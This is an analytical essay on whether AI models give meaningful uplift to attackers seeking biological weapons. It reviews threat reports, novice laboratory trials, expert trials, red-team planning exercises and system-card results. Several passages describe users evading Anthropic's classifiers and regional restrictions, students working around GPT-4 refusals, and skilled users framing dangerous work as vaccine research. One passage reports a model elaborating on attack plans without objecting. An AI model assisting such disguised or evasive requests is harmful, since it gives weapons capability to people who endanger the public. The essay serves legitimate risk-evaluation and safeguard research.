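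Earlier threat reports also give a mixed picture. Anthropic's August 2025 report described a criminal who sold ransomware but seemed unable to build its central parts without Claude, which suggests uplift to someone with little skill. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that malicious users were mostly adding AI to old methods to work faster and were not gaining new offensive abilities from its models.

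In the weapons cases that Anthropic described in 2026, people who already knew their hardware used AI to supply a skill they needed. One cell in Yemen used Claude instead of software engineers to write rocket guidance software, and its test launch appears to have failed. These users knew some parts of the task but not others, so a trial that sorted participants by a single credential could easily misclassify them.

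The biology cases fit the argument about the tail better, at least in who the users were. Anthropic described five cases involving working scientists, several of them on state-supported projects. The Greek news site Enikos, summarizing a New York Times analysis, also reports that pathogen-related requests appeared to come from state laboratories. But Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm. Volz, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, reported that the company could not determine whether the research was legitimate.

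Anthropic's safeguards did not stop all of the work in these cases, despite headlines that the company had blocked it. According to Anthropic, its filters blocked requests for help with a grant application for research on making a virus spread more easily. They also restricted a bird flu researcher to weaker models, whose help the company judged to be mostly clerical. But Claude drafted another virus researcher's entire grant application in about an hour, and the work in two cases involving venoms and toxins went ahead largely unhindered. Anthropic banned accounts after investigating.

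Anthropic says that it designed the filter to keep novices from making known biological weapons, and that the toxin researchers were working on new compounds. A safeguard built around what novices might ask can let through an expert's more specialized requests, which is a practical reason to study trained users.

It is unclear how much closer AI brought any of these scientists to a weapon. Anthropic says the cases show that researchers linked to states of concern routinely evade its controls, but are not evidence of imminent biological threats. It searched 30 days of activity associated with those states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Drew Endy, a Stanford synthetic biologist quoted by Enikos, considers the effect of current chatbots on biological risk relatively limited.

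### The attackers missing from the record

Thomas Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, points out in Enikos that nobody knows how many biological plots failed, how many the authorities prevented, or how many the plotters abandoned because the work was too hard. The terrorism data have a similar gap. Clauset and colleagues left out more than 17,000 attacks with no recorded casualties, and the database would not include a plot that someone quietly gave up.

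These missing failures are a particular problem for estimating uplift. If 100 untrained attackers each have a 1 percent chance of success and two trained attackers each have a 50 percent chance, we would expect one success from each group. Someone who saw only the successes would think that half of all attackers were trained, when the true share is about 2 percent. The successes would correctly show who could already succeed without AI. But AI adds danger by turning failures into successes, and 99 of the 100 expected failures would be among the untrained. We cannot learn from past successes whether AI could help those people succeed.

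Developers' records are also incomplete, because skilled attackers are harder to detect. A user who states a harmful purpose is easy to catch, and Anthropic treats this openness as a sign of low sophistication. A skilled user can present the same work as vaccine research. If a developer notices half of its careless attackers but only one in 20 of its careful ones, a report of ten careless attackers and one careful one would suggest that there were about 20 of each.

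Which attackers a developer finds also depends on where it looks. The five biology cases involved people evading Anthropic's regional restrictions, and the 30-day search covered institutions linked to adversarial states. A malicious biologist with an ordinary account in a permitted country would have given Anthropic fewer reasons to investigate.

When people run an open-weight model on their own computers, no developer has a log of what they do. Anthropic learned of some locally run models only because the same people also used Claude. For example, someone who appeared to be a consultant for Mali's intelligence service used Claude to build a surveillance system that runs on local models, so banning the account did not stop the system. A defense researcher in China ran a private model alongside Claude. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot rely on its own monitoring to find out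 later who misused them.

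## What trials with novices found, and whom they describe

Records of real attacks leave out most failures and have no comparison group. A randomized trial records failures and has a comparison group, but it covers only the people it recruits, and the largest trials in biology have recruited novices. Their results can still be relevant to more dangerous people if some novices gained much more than others, or if the novices failed for reasons that would not stop someone with training.

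### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues ran the largest public trial of AI and novices in a physical laboratory. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Half came from biological fields, about a third from other sciences and engineering, and the rest mostly from the humanities.

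Participants worked alone on five tasks over 39 four-hour sessions. They measured liquids, grew human cells, assembled DNA, produced a harmless virus and measured RNA. Together, the tasks resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers set goals but gave no instructions, and participants had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked.

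Everyone took a four-hour course in using AI before the researchers assigned them to a group. One group of 76 people had only the internet, while the other 77 people also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that block dangerous requests. Participants put secret codes on their samples, and couriers mixed the two groups' samples, so the staff assessing the work did not know who had used AI.

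The primary outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three, and so did five of the 76 without it. Biologists and professional forecasters had predicted success rates of 27 percent with AI and 12 percent without. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language account from the nonprofit that ran the trial, explains that one or two lucky participants can change a result like this. If two more people with AI had finished, the risk ratio would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79.

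The individual tasks provide more information because more people completed them. The percentages below follow from the differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues reported.

| Task | Success with internet only | Success with AI | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
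| Producing the virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Growing cells came closest, with a P value of 0.059, meaning that if AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this favorable to AI about 6 percent of the time. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80 percent succeeded with AI and 63 percent without it, with a P value of 0.025. That is some evidence of a benefit, though the researchers tested several tasks without adjusting for the higher chance of a false positive. Almost everyone who succeeded was in this group, so the risk ratio hardly moved, from 1.25 to 1.28, and the result does not show that persistent people gain more from AI.

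AI also seemed to speed people up. Those with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average, and typically needed three attempts instead of four. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of those steps, a larger share of people with AI than without it reached the step. These results are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. In a statistical model that accounted for the order of the steps, the probability that AI helped people advance was between 81 and 96 percent, depending on the task.

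Hong and colleagues argue that people who get further may be more likely to succeed eventually. This matters for a determined attacker, who has no eight-week deadline. But some of the progress was only in speed. In the DNA task, people with AI first requested materials sooner than the others but requested the correct materials at about the same rate.

### What the pooled estimate limits

The low completion rates left the trial with little statistical power, so after seeing the results Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one model. They estimated that AI would multiply a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42. If the model is right, there is a 95 percent probability that the true value lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95 percent credible interval). They concluded that average uplift per task was probably modest. That is reasonable, but an analysis chosen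 afterwards deserves less weight than one planned in advance.

The estimate limits the average gain but not any one person's gain. If 20 percent of people complete a task without AI, a ratio of 1.42 means about eight extra successes per hundred people, and all eight could come from a small group that gained a great deal.

The model could not have revealed such a group. As Hong and colleagues describe it, the model accounts for differences in skill between participants and in AI's usefulness between tasks, but not for AI helping some people more than others at the same task.

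The upper limit of 2.62 also applies to a single task, and an attack involves many. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.42 at each of three independent tasks, the chance of completing all three would be about 2.9 times as high. The modelled estimate for the trial's own core sequence was lower, at 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, so the estimate excludes any help AI might give with obtaining them. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

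### Did some novices gain much more than others?

The nine people who completed the core sequence are the closest this trial has to a group of highly capable attackers. Five of them used only the internet, so a few novices can get that far without AI. The other four had AI, but there is no way to tell which of them needed it.

Hong and colleagues tested whether the benefit of AI varied with participants' reasoning scores, biology experience or previous experience with AI. They could do this only for the task of growing cells, because too few people succeeded at the harder tasks. They found no sign that any of the three traits changed the benefit (P = 0.90 for reasoning, 0.27 for biology experience and 0.12 for AI experience).

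These tests were too imprecise to rule out large differences. The table compares AI's effect on the odds of success for a participant one standard deviation above average (roughly the top sixth) with its effect for an average participant. A factor of 2 would mean that AI multiplied the stronger participant's odds by twice as much as the average participant's.

| Trait | Change in AI's effect for a participant one standard deviation above average | 95% interval |
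|---|---|---|
| Reasoning score | 0.94 | 0.39 to 2.27 |
| Biology experience | 0.68 | 0.34 to 1.36 |
| Previous AI experience | 0.57 | 0.28 to 1.16 |

All three estimates are below 1, which would mean that the more capable novices gained less. The argument about the tail implies the opposite, but chance could easily explain this result. The data are also consistent with strong reasoners getting more than twice the average benefit.

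The comparison also covers a narrow range of people. Participants averaged about 5 out of 30 for biology experience, with a standard deviation of just under 5, so the test mainly compared people who had almost no laboratory experience with people who had a little. The trial included nobody with a score around 25, which would be about four standard deviations above the average, and a trend among beginners may not continue that far.

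Growing cells was also a poor task for detecting large gains among capable people, because more than half of the participants without AI managed it, leaving the strongest little room to improve. Each standard deviation increase in reasoning score multiplied the odds of success by 1.91 across the two arms, although participants took the reasoning test at the end of the trial, when some had already left. The harder tasks left more room for AI to help strong reasoners, but too few participants succeeded at them to check whether it did.

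Heavier use of AI did not predict success at growing cells either. Some participants hardly used the models, while others generated up to 1.4 million tokens, the word fragments that models process. Each standard deviation of extra use was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success, but the interval ran from 0.71 to 2.73. Participants chose how much to use the models, and those who were stuck probably asked more questions, which could hide a real benefit.

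How much someone uses a model is also a poor measure of their skill with it. A person who asks one precise question and checks the answer uses fewer tokens than one who goes back and forth with the model for hours. In the AI arm, 40 percent of participants never uploaded an image, though the models could have examined photographs of their work. Hong and colleagues suggest that getting good help may take more prompting skill than a four-hour course provides.

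The trial's rules limited how persistent participants could be. They attended 37 of the 39 sessions on average, but they could not study the tasks or use their assigned tools outside those sessions. Even the most persistent participant therefore had at most 156 hours, which an attacker could spend in a month.

### Good answers at a computer, but often worse than the model's own

AI made a much larger difference on tasks that ended with an answer on a screen. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* used models from about the same period as the laboratory trial, and novices with AI scored higher than those without it on seven of eight sets of tasks. The paper's headline result is that AI made novices 4.16 times as accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but that interval is for an odds ratio. Accuracy was about 5 percent without AI and just over 17 percent with it, which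 is roughly three and a half times as high.

The same ten novices answered all the question-based tests, usually with two people per question. They alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed order, which keeps differences in ability from distorting the comparison. But ten people are too few to show how much uplift varies across novices in general, let alone how large it is for the most capable 1%.

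On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with AI did better than experts who had only the internet. In a test of virology troubleshooting, novices scored 5 percent without AI and 28 percent with it, compared with 22 percent for the experts. Experts scored higher in molecular biology, with 33 percent compared with 25 percent for novices with AI. The novices had more time, up to an hour and a half per question on most of the tests, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes.

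No expert in the study used AI, so it cannot show whether experts would gain more or less than the novices did. Participants with technical backgrounds did the programming and planning tasks, and one of these, a long virology planning exercise, suggests that experts might gain less. People with AI scored 53 percent and people without it scored 58 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers had given everyone the main scientific paper on the subject and suspect that this removed much of the help AI could have offered. Experts often already know which paper to read. The evidence is weak, though, because the instructions for participants omitted a required part of the exercise.

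On most of the tests, the best model working alone also outscored the novices who had AI. In molecular biology, the model scored 49 percent and the novices with AI averaged 25 percent, so a novice who copied the model's answers would have nearly doubled that average. On another biology test, the model scored 61 percent and the novices with AI scored 42 percent. Part of the gap may come from the choice of model, since the novices had several and could not know which was best.

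About 83 percent of the participants with AI tried to verify its output, and half expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models. Even so, when participants with AI said they were 100 percent confident, they were right only about 45 percent of the time.

Someone practiced with AI might therefore close much of the gap without learning any biology, by knowing which model to use and when to trust its answers. An expert using the model could in principle do better than the model alone. Suppose that whether the expert gets a question right on the molecular biology test is independent of whether the model does, and that the expert can always tell which of two answers is correct. Then the pair would score 66 percent, compared with 33 for the expert alone and 49 for the model alone. If the model correctly answered every question the expert did, the pair would score 49 percent.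 An expert who rejected correct answers, as the novices apparently did, could score below the model.

Novices with AI outscored the best model on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions, 28 percent to 21 percent. The researchers attribute this to the back-and-forth between person and model. But a few participants found questions from the exam posted online, and the researchers ended that part of the study early, so the result is poor evidence that novices improve on a model's answers.

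The gap may have grown since. The Hindustan Times reported in 2026 that the latest models working alone scored between 55 and 61 percent on the virology test, around twice what the novices achieved with the previous year's models. Nobody knows how much better novices would do with the newer models.

### When the advice is wrong

The computer study and the laboratory trial used similar models but found very different uplift. One explanation is tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. Participants in both arms of Hong and colleagues' trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, which suggests that they needed to see the techniques performed.

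Another explanation is that the models were often wrong. They gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but in the DNA task they frequently produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The DNA task was the only one of the five in which the AI arm had a lower success rate. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior researchers, told the Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Over the eight weeks, people with AI lost confidence in it, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

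SecureBio and RAND's later analysis of the participants' conversations supports this second explanation. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that the models frequently gave incorrect advice and concludes that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier.

The two explanations have different consequences for a trained attacker. If novices failed because they lacked practical skill, a trained attacker would already have that skill and could use the model's advice. If they failed because the advice was wrong, a trained attacker might recognize the mistake but would still need the right answer.

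A simple model shows how much it helps to recognize bad advice. Suppose success depends on a single decision. The AI recommends the right choice with probability *a*, and a person working alone would choose correctly with probability *p*. Someone who always follows the AI succeeds with probability *a*. Someone who spots every error, and then falls back on their own judgment, succeeds with probability *a* + (1 − *a*)*p*. Their gains from AI are:

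*gain for a person who always trusts the AI = a − p*

*gain for a person who spots every error = a(1 − p)*

The next table compares three people at different levels of AI accuracy, using invented numbers. The gains are in percentage points.

| How often the AI is right | Trusting novice, 20% alone | Novice who spots errors, 20% alone | Expert who spots errors, 70% alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −10 | +8 | +3 |
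| 50% | +30 | +40 | +15 |
| 90% | +70 | +72 | +27 |

When the AI is usually wrong, it harms the trusting novice but helps people who can spot its errors. A null result among novices therefore does not rule out uplift for trained people, especially on a task like the DNA assembly, where the models made many mistakes. As the AI improves, the ability to spot errors matters less, and the trusting novice nearly catches up with the error-spotting novice. The expert gains less than the error-spotting novice at every level of AI accuracy because the expert was already likely to succeed.

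This calculation may understate the advantage of recognizing a good answer, because someone who can recognize one can keep asking until it appears. If an AI is right half the time, three independent tries would include at least one correct answer 88 percent of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because a model often repeats the same mistake.

The DNA task also gives reason not to expect too much from error detection. Participants could have their DNA sequenced and compare the result with the target, usually the next day, so they could find out that they had failed, yet few succeeded. A novice who learns that the product is wrong may not know which step caused the problem, and training would help most with that diagnosis.

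In an earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues recorded some of the mistakes that slowed novices down (*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, 2025). They asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet. Three people in the AI group finished on their first attempt, compared with one in the other group. If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in its favor about a quarter of the time.

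The gap narrowed when participants could try again. Four participants with AI and three without it finished within two attempts, and chemical analysis confirmed the protein for three of the four with AI and two of the three without. Staff also helped participants who were stuck, sometimes by suggesting another prompt, so the results do not show what either group could have done without that help.

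The observations from this pilot are more informative than the counts. While preparing it, the researchers tried a version of ChatGPT with voice and video, which often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. A trained person would ignore that instruction. The researchers thought o1 had largely fixed this problem, but participants complained that its answers were so detailed that reading them slowed the work. Someone who knew what to skip would presumably have lost less time.

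Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that studies like theirs should concentrate on recording where people go wrong, because participants differ too much in aptitude and motivation for a significance test to be useful. Such records would help an evaluator judge which failures a trained person would have avoided. The researchers also suggest an AI arm of at least 100 people for an attacker with a 1 percent chance of giving up after each failure. This is less convincing, because recruiting 100 ordinary volunteers does not make any of them that persistent.

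The laboratory trials are also becoming outdated. Participants used models released no later than August 2025, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that models' advice became more accurate between then and 2026. They contrast a mid-2025 model that chose the wrong DNA pieces and assembly method with a 2026 model that chose the right ones. If the advice has improved this much, the simple model above implies that novices who trust AI would gain the most, so the laboratory trial's null result may no longer hold for novices like its participants.

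Only another trial with people could test this, and trials are slow. METR, an AI evaluation nonprofit that helped set up the laboratory trial, reports that the trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work (METR, 2026). METR expects later trials to be quicker, but lists teaching novices to get the most out of new models as one of the unsolved problems.

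## What trials with trained participants found

Trained people have advantages in using AI but need its help less, and trials with novices cannot show which effect is larger. The direct test is to give people with different amounts of training the same tasks, with and without AI. Few researchers have done this in biology, and those who tested trained people asked them for written answers and plans, so their results do not cover laboratory work.

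### How much GPT-4 helped OpenAI's experts

OpenAI's 2024 study is one of the earliest of these trials and the most disputed. Its five tasks covered the stages of making a biological weapon, from the initial idea to release. GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students. It also raised completeness, or how much of the necessary detail an answer included, by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. OpenAI called the improvement mild and reported that none of the differences was statistically significant.

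That last claim depends on how many tests the researchers ran. The more tests they run, the more likely it is that at least one will look significant by luck. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the usual 5 percent threshold by the number of tests, so with ten tests, only results with a P value below 0.5 percent count as significant. OpenAI tested each task separately, for each group and each measure, and no result was significant at the corrected threshold.

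Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that OpenAI should not have used the correction for multiple comparisons. He said it suits a researcher who makes many comparisons without a clear idea of what to expect. In his view, OpenAI had one obvious question, whether GPT-4 makes people more accurate, and could have answered it with a single test of total accuracy. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been statistically significant without the correction.

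Marcus is right about this, and "not significant" was a misleading summary of the experts' results. The evidence is still only moderate. OpenAI does not specify in the footnote whether it means the experts, the students or both. It also used one-sided tests, which can detect only improvement and let a smaller gap count as significant. GPT-4 probably helped the experts somewhat on these tasks.

Marcus also looked at how many experts did very well, which is more relevant to the most capable attackers. OpenAI had treated a score of 8 out of 10 as a sign of increased concern. On the formulation task, 4 of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached that score, compared with 1 of the 25 without it. Marcus suggested that GPT-4 had made experts four times as likely to succeed, and thought it shocking that neither OpenAI nor the press had mentioned this.

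Five successes are too few to support that conclusion. Suppose GPT-4 made no difference, and the same five experts would have reached 8 whichever group they were in. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that random assignment would put at least four of them in the GPT-4 group:

*[C(25, 4) × C(25, 1) + C(25, 5)] / C(50, 5) = 369,380 / 2,118,760 ≈ 0.17*

Here *C(n, k)* is the number of ways to choose *k* people from *n*. A gap this large would therefore appear by luck alone about one time in six. A rough 95 percent interval for the fourfold ratio runs from 0.5 to 33, so the data are consistent with GPT-4 doing anything from halving an expert's chance to multiplying it by about 30. Marcus also picked this task out of five after seeing the results, which makes a striking ratio easier to find.

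On all five tasks, more experts reached a score of 8 with GPT-4 than without it. In another calculation, Marcus compared this to flipping five coins and getting five tails, which happens 1 time in 32, or about 3 percent of the time. But coin flips are independent, and the results on the five tasks may not be, because the same 50 experts did all of them. If the more capable biologists happened to be assigned to the GPT-4 group, that group would tend to do better on every task.

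How much this matters depends on how well a person's result on one task predicts their result on another. If the group differences roughly follow a bell curve, the chance of five favorable results rises to about 8 percent when the correlation between tasks is 0.2, and to about 17 percent when it is 0.5.

OpenAI also counted how many of the five tasks each person passed and compared the two groups, which is a sounder way to use all the tasks. Experts with GPT-4 passed more tasks whether the passing threshold was 7 or 8. OpenAI called the effects moderately large, but they were not statistically significant.

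The experts' gain was 0.63 points larger than the students', but the results don't establish a real difference between the two. With 25 people in each of the four groups, that gap would be statistically significant only if participants' average scores had a standard deviation below about 0.8 points, a narrow spread on a ten-point scale.

Even a significant gap between experts and students would not have shown the effect of skill alone, because the experts used a different version of GPT-4 that rarely refused. By OpenAI's count, about 10 percent of the students' conversations included a refusal, compared with 1 percent of the experts', and students spent some of their time trying to get around the safeguards. The experts' version also gave longer lists and more figures, which may have raised their scores regardless of their skill.

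The students were not beginners either. Their median age was 25, and OpenAI found them more educated and experienced than it had intended. On two of the five tasks, GPT-4 raised their performance to the level of experts who had only the internet.

### The team mattered more than the model

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a study for RAND, gave participants much more time. Teams of three played malicious groups planning a biological attack. They had seven weeks, and each person could work up to 80 hours. Eight specialists scored each plan from 1 to 9, four for biological feasibility and four for operational feasibility. The overall score was the square root of the product of the two scores, so that a plan strong on one side and weak on the other would score poorly.

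Mouton and colleagues meant 12 of their 15 teams to combine a strategist, someone with relevant biology experience and someone who knew language models. Plans from the four teams with only the internet averaged 3.52 points. Those from the eight that also had one of two models from 2023 averaged 3.30, and no plan scored high enough to be called satisfactory. The reported test statistic implies a 95 percent interval for the difference of about −1.2 to +0.8 points, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. One of the models also refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to the internet.

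The remaining three teams had unusual backgrounds. All three worked on the same scenario, so their scores can be compared with those of three ordinary teams.

| Team's background | Internet only | With model A | With model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed research team | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| Operational experience, but little experience of biology or AI | No team | 2.12 | 1.25 |
| Highly experienced with AI, but not with biology or operations | No team | No team | 5.24 |

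The AI specialists wrote the highest-scoring plan of all 15 teams. Only four specialist graders scored it, and they skipped the group discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Taking off half a point would still leave it more than a point above every other team's plan in the table.

Mouton and colleagues read the team's conversations and concluded that skill at using AI did not explain its performance. They found that the members' experience in getting past refusals had not helped much, and that the members had read the scientific literature diligently and interpreted it well. If that is right, the best team stood out for persistence and general research ability, which the researchers had not selected for and a biology degree would not have revealed. One team is very little evidence, but its result is a reason not to rely on credentials alone to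 find the most capable people.

Mouton and colleagues concluded that differences between teams appeared to matter more than access to AI. Their design cannot show which kind of team AI helped most, because all the teams of the two unusual kinds had access to it. The AI specialists, for example, might have scored just as highly with only the internet.

### When training did not protect people from errors

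In the earlier calculation about bad advice, the expert spotted every error. *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (Esvelt, 2025) found that real biologists could fall well short of this. Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had helped write a report warning that mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms made from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life, could be catastrophic. Before the report was published, he could ask a question whose answer was neither on the internet nor in a model's training data.

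He gave twelve people with graduate training in biology an hour to predict what would happen if someone created and released such bacteria. Ten had Claude Sonnet 3.5 and web search, and two had only web search. The people with Claude averaged 28.5 out of 100, and the two without it averaged 43.5. A magazine article from 2010 scored 36 on the same scale. Two people are too few to show that AI made the answers worse, but it clearly did not lead the biologists to the right answer.

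Claude often told them, wrongly, that the bacteria could not grow, and most of them seemed to accept its first answer. Esvelt then questioned the same model himself. He tried not to give it any hints, but he kept asking for examples and told it to reconsider its claims whether or not they were correct. The summary Claude wrote afterward scored 80.2. A smaller model, Haiku 3.5, scored about 5 even with his prompting.

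The same model was nearly useless to ten trained biologists and very useful to an eleventh, Esvelt. It is hard to tell how much of the difference came from his way of asking questions, because he already knew the answer and admits that this helped him avoid the tangents that distracted the others. Separating the two explanations would require teaching his questioning technique to biologists who did not know the answer. Another limitation is that copies of Claude Sonnet 3.5 did the grading.

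The question was also unusually hard. The 43 people who wrote the report and an accompanying article all doubted at first that mirror bacteria could flourish in the wild. A biologist would probably find it easier to spot a mistake in a routine procedure. Training in a field helps people catch errors already known in that field, which may be of little use to someone looking for a new kind of weapon.

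Esvelt suggests that a model may pass through four stages. At first it cannot reason about a threat. It then becomes useful to an expert who already knows of the threat, later to an expert who does not, and finally to an unskilled person. That order would support the earlier argument that novice uplift is a late signal. But he tested two models on one threat, and neither had reached the third or fourth stage. He also warns that a new model could skip a stage.

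### Newer models and doctoral-level biologists

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI developers and credited only Anthropic with a trial measuring human uplift. Much of the later evidence about experts therefore comes from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. Anthropic has an interest in the results, though it paid outside firms to do some of the design and grading.

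In Anthropic's main trial, biologists with doctorates or equivalent expertise write a complete procedure for reconstructing a difficult virus. The scoring checks for 18 critical failures, any of which would probably ruin the procedure. The table shows what Anthropic reported up to Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025. The gains in the third column are calculated from the scores and ratios in its card.

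| Model | Average score, relative to control group | Gain in average score | Average critical failures with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1.32 times | 0.10 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.82 times | 0.22 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.97 times | 0.33 | 5.8 |

Opus 4.5 nearly doubled the experts' average score, from about 0.34 to 0.67. Only 10 people used the model and 11 did not, so the true ratio could be quite different from 1.97. The procedures averaged 5.8 critical failures, so the typical one would not have worked. An improvement of this size may bring people closer to success or may still leave all of them short of it.

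The ratio is a poor measure of progress. It hardly changed between the trials of Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, but the gain in points grew by half. Anthropic gave everyone in the later trial four days instead of two, and the control group also improved. Ratios also make uplift look smaller among skilled people. If full marks are 1, as the scores suggest, and the control group averages 0.5, the group with AI can score at most twice as much. A trial with better biologists could therefore produce a ratio below 1.97 even if AI gave everyone who used it a perfect procedure.

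Anthropic repeated the trial in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. Twelve biologists used the new model, 10 used Claude Opus 4.6 and 6 had only the internet. Those with Mythos Preview did significantly better than the internet-only group. They averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those using Opus 4.6. The comparison with Opus 4.6 is a closer measure of the marginal risk of a new release, because Opus 4.6 already existed.

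The best procedures matter more than the average one for the argument about the tail. The best procedures from the Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 groups each had two critical failures, so the newer model apparently improved the average procedure but not the best one. With only 10 or 12 people in a group, though, the best result depends heavily on who took part. Anthropic reports that nobody produced a complete procedure and that all but two procedures had at least four critical failures.

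In five further runs, Mythos Preview worked alone with extra tools and averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the biologists who used it. A typical doctoral-level biologist therefore added little or nothing to the written procedure the model could produce alone, and a novice who submitted that procedure unchanged might have scored about as well. Carrying out the procedure would be harder, as Anthropic notes that this work is difficult for experts even with perfect instructions.

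A second trial gave ten doctoral-level biologists, none of whom had worked on weapons or biodefense, up to 16 hours to plan a catastrophic biological attack using Mythos Preview. Outside graders found no plan that had both benefited greatly from the model and was likely to succeed. They also noticed that the model sometimes elaborated on participants' unworkable ideas without objecting.

Specialists in virology and biodefense did better in a separate exercise, in which Anthropic asked more than a dozen of them to develop scenarios with the model. Most reached a plan that they judged to have only narrow gaps. Anthropic assumes that such experts could find a credible route to catastrophe without the model, so their better results do not show greater uplift. It therefore asked them how much the model had helped. The median answer was 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning it saved them meaningful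 time, and nobody gave it a 4.

Several of these experts independently said the model helped most with subjects they knew least about. One cautioned that this might be partly an illusion, since people find it harder to notice errors outside their own field. If so, the experts' highest ratings of uplift will be their least reliable.

### Specialists, generalists and a model that both can use

In September 2026, Anthropic published a more direct comparison of expertise in its card for Claude Mythos 5.1. Five teams, each pairing a doctoral-level biologist with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists.

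The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Specialists would probably have done much better than generalists without AI, so the near-equal results with AI suggest that the generalists gained more. But Anthropic describes no teams that worked without the model, so the size of the gap without AI is a guess. Seven of the nine participants asked thought they could not have completed the task without the model, but their opinions cannot substitute for a control group.

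Knowledge still helped in some ways. The specialists spotted technical problems that the model had missed, such as resistance genes that interfere with one another. In other exercises, Anthropic found that the model confidently stated quantities that turned out to be guesses, and that users who knew how to challenge it caught more of its errors. A group of Anthropic's science fellows who tried to design a dangerous agent needed their subject knowledge to ask questions that produced useful answers, and their plans were only marginally feasible.

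These findings rest on the judgments of very few people. Two of the three chemistry experts who tested Mythos 5.1 rated its help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and the third found it useless. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment from 2026, accepts Anthropic's overall conclusion but criticizes the company for relying on subjective ratings from perhaps fewer than ten experts and disclosing no third-party check.

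The same weakness affects conclusions that a model would help capable attackers. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. The warning is serious, since Anthropic has little reason to exaggerate the danger of its own product, but it is a judgment rather than a measurement of how much such attackers would gain.

### Does uplift rise with skill?

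The trials that compared people with different amounts of training had mixed results. Experts gained more than students in OpenAI's trial, but novices gained more than technical participants on the easiest tasks in Aguirre and colleagues' hacking trial. Neither difference is firmly established, but both could be real.

Task difficulty may explain the difference. Hardly anyone in OpenAI's study scored 9 or 10 on most of the tasks, so the experts had plenty of room to improve, whereas the technical participants probably needed little help with the easiest hacking tasks. A trial at only one level of difficulty could therefore be misleading about how skill affects uplift in general, whatever its result.

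Which group gains more can also depend on the unit of measurement. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, AI raised novices' accuracy by about 12 percentage points, to about 3.5 times what it was without AI. The experts using Claude Opus 4.5 gained 33 points, if their scores are read as percentages, which roughly doubled their scores. The novices therefore had the larger relative gain, but the experts gained more points. The tasks and models differed, so the figures can't be used to rank the two groups, but the same disagreement could arise within a single well-designed trial.

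How much AI raises the chance of a complete success matters more for estimating danger than either of these. None of the trials with experts measured it well. In Anthropic's virus trial, nobody completed the procedure with or without AI, so there was no way to estimate how many additional successes an improvement in average score would produce.

There also appears to be no published trial in which experienced laboratory scientists did physical work with and without AI, so it is still unknown how much AI would add to their work at the bench. Hong and colleagues noted in early 2026 that hands-on studies were rare, and that earlier ones had involved ten people or fewer. Written trials test the part of the job that a model can now do almost as well alone as with a person's help.

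## Calculating whether a trial could detect a rare, large effect

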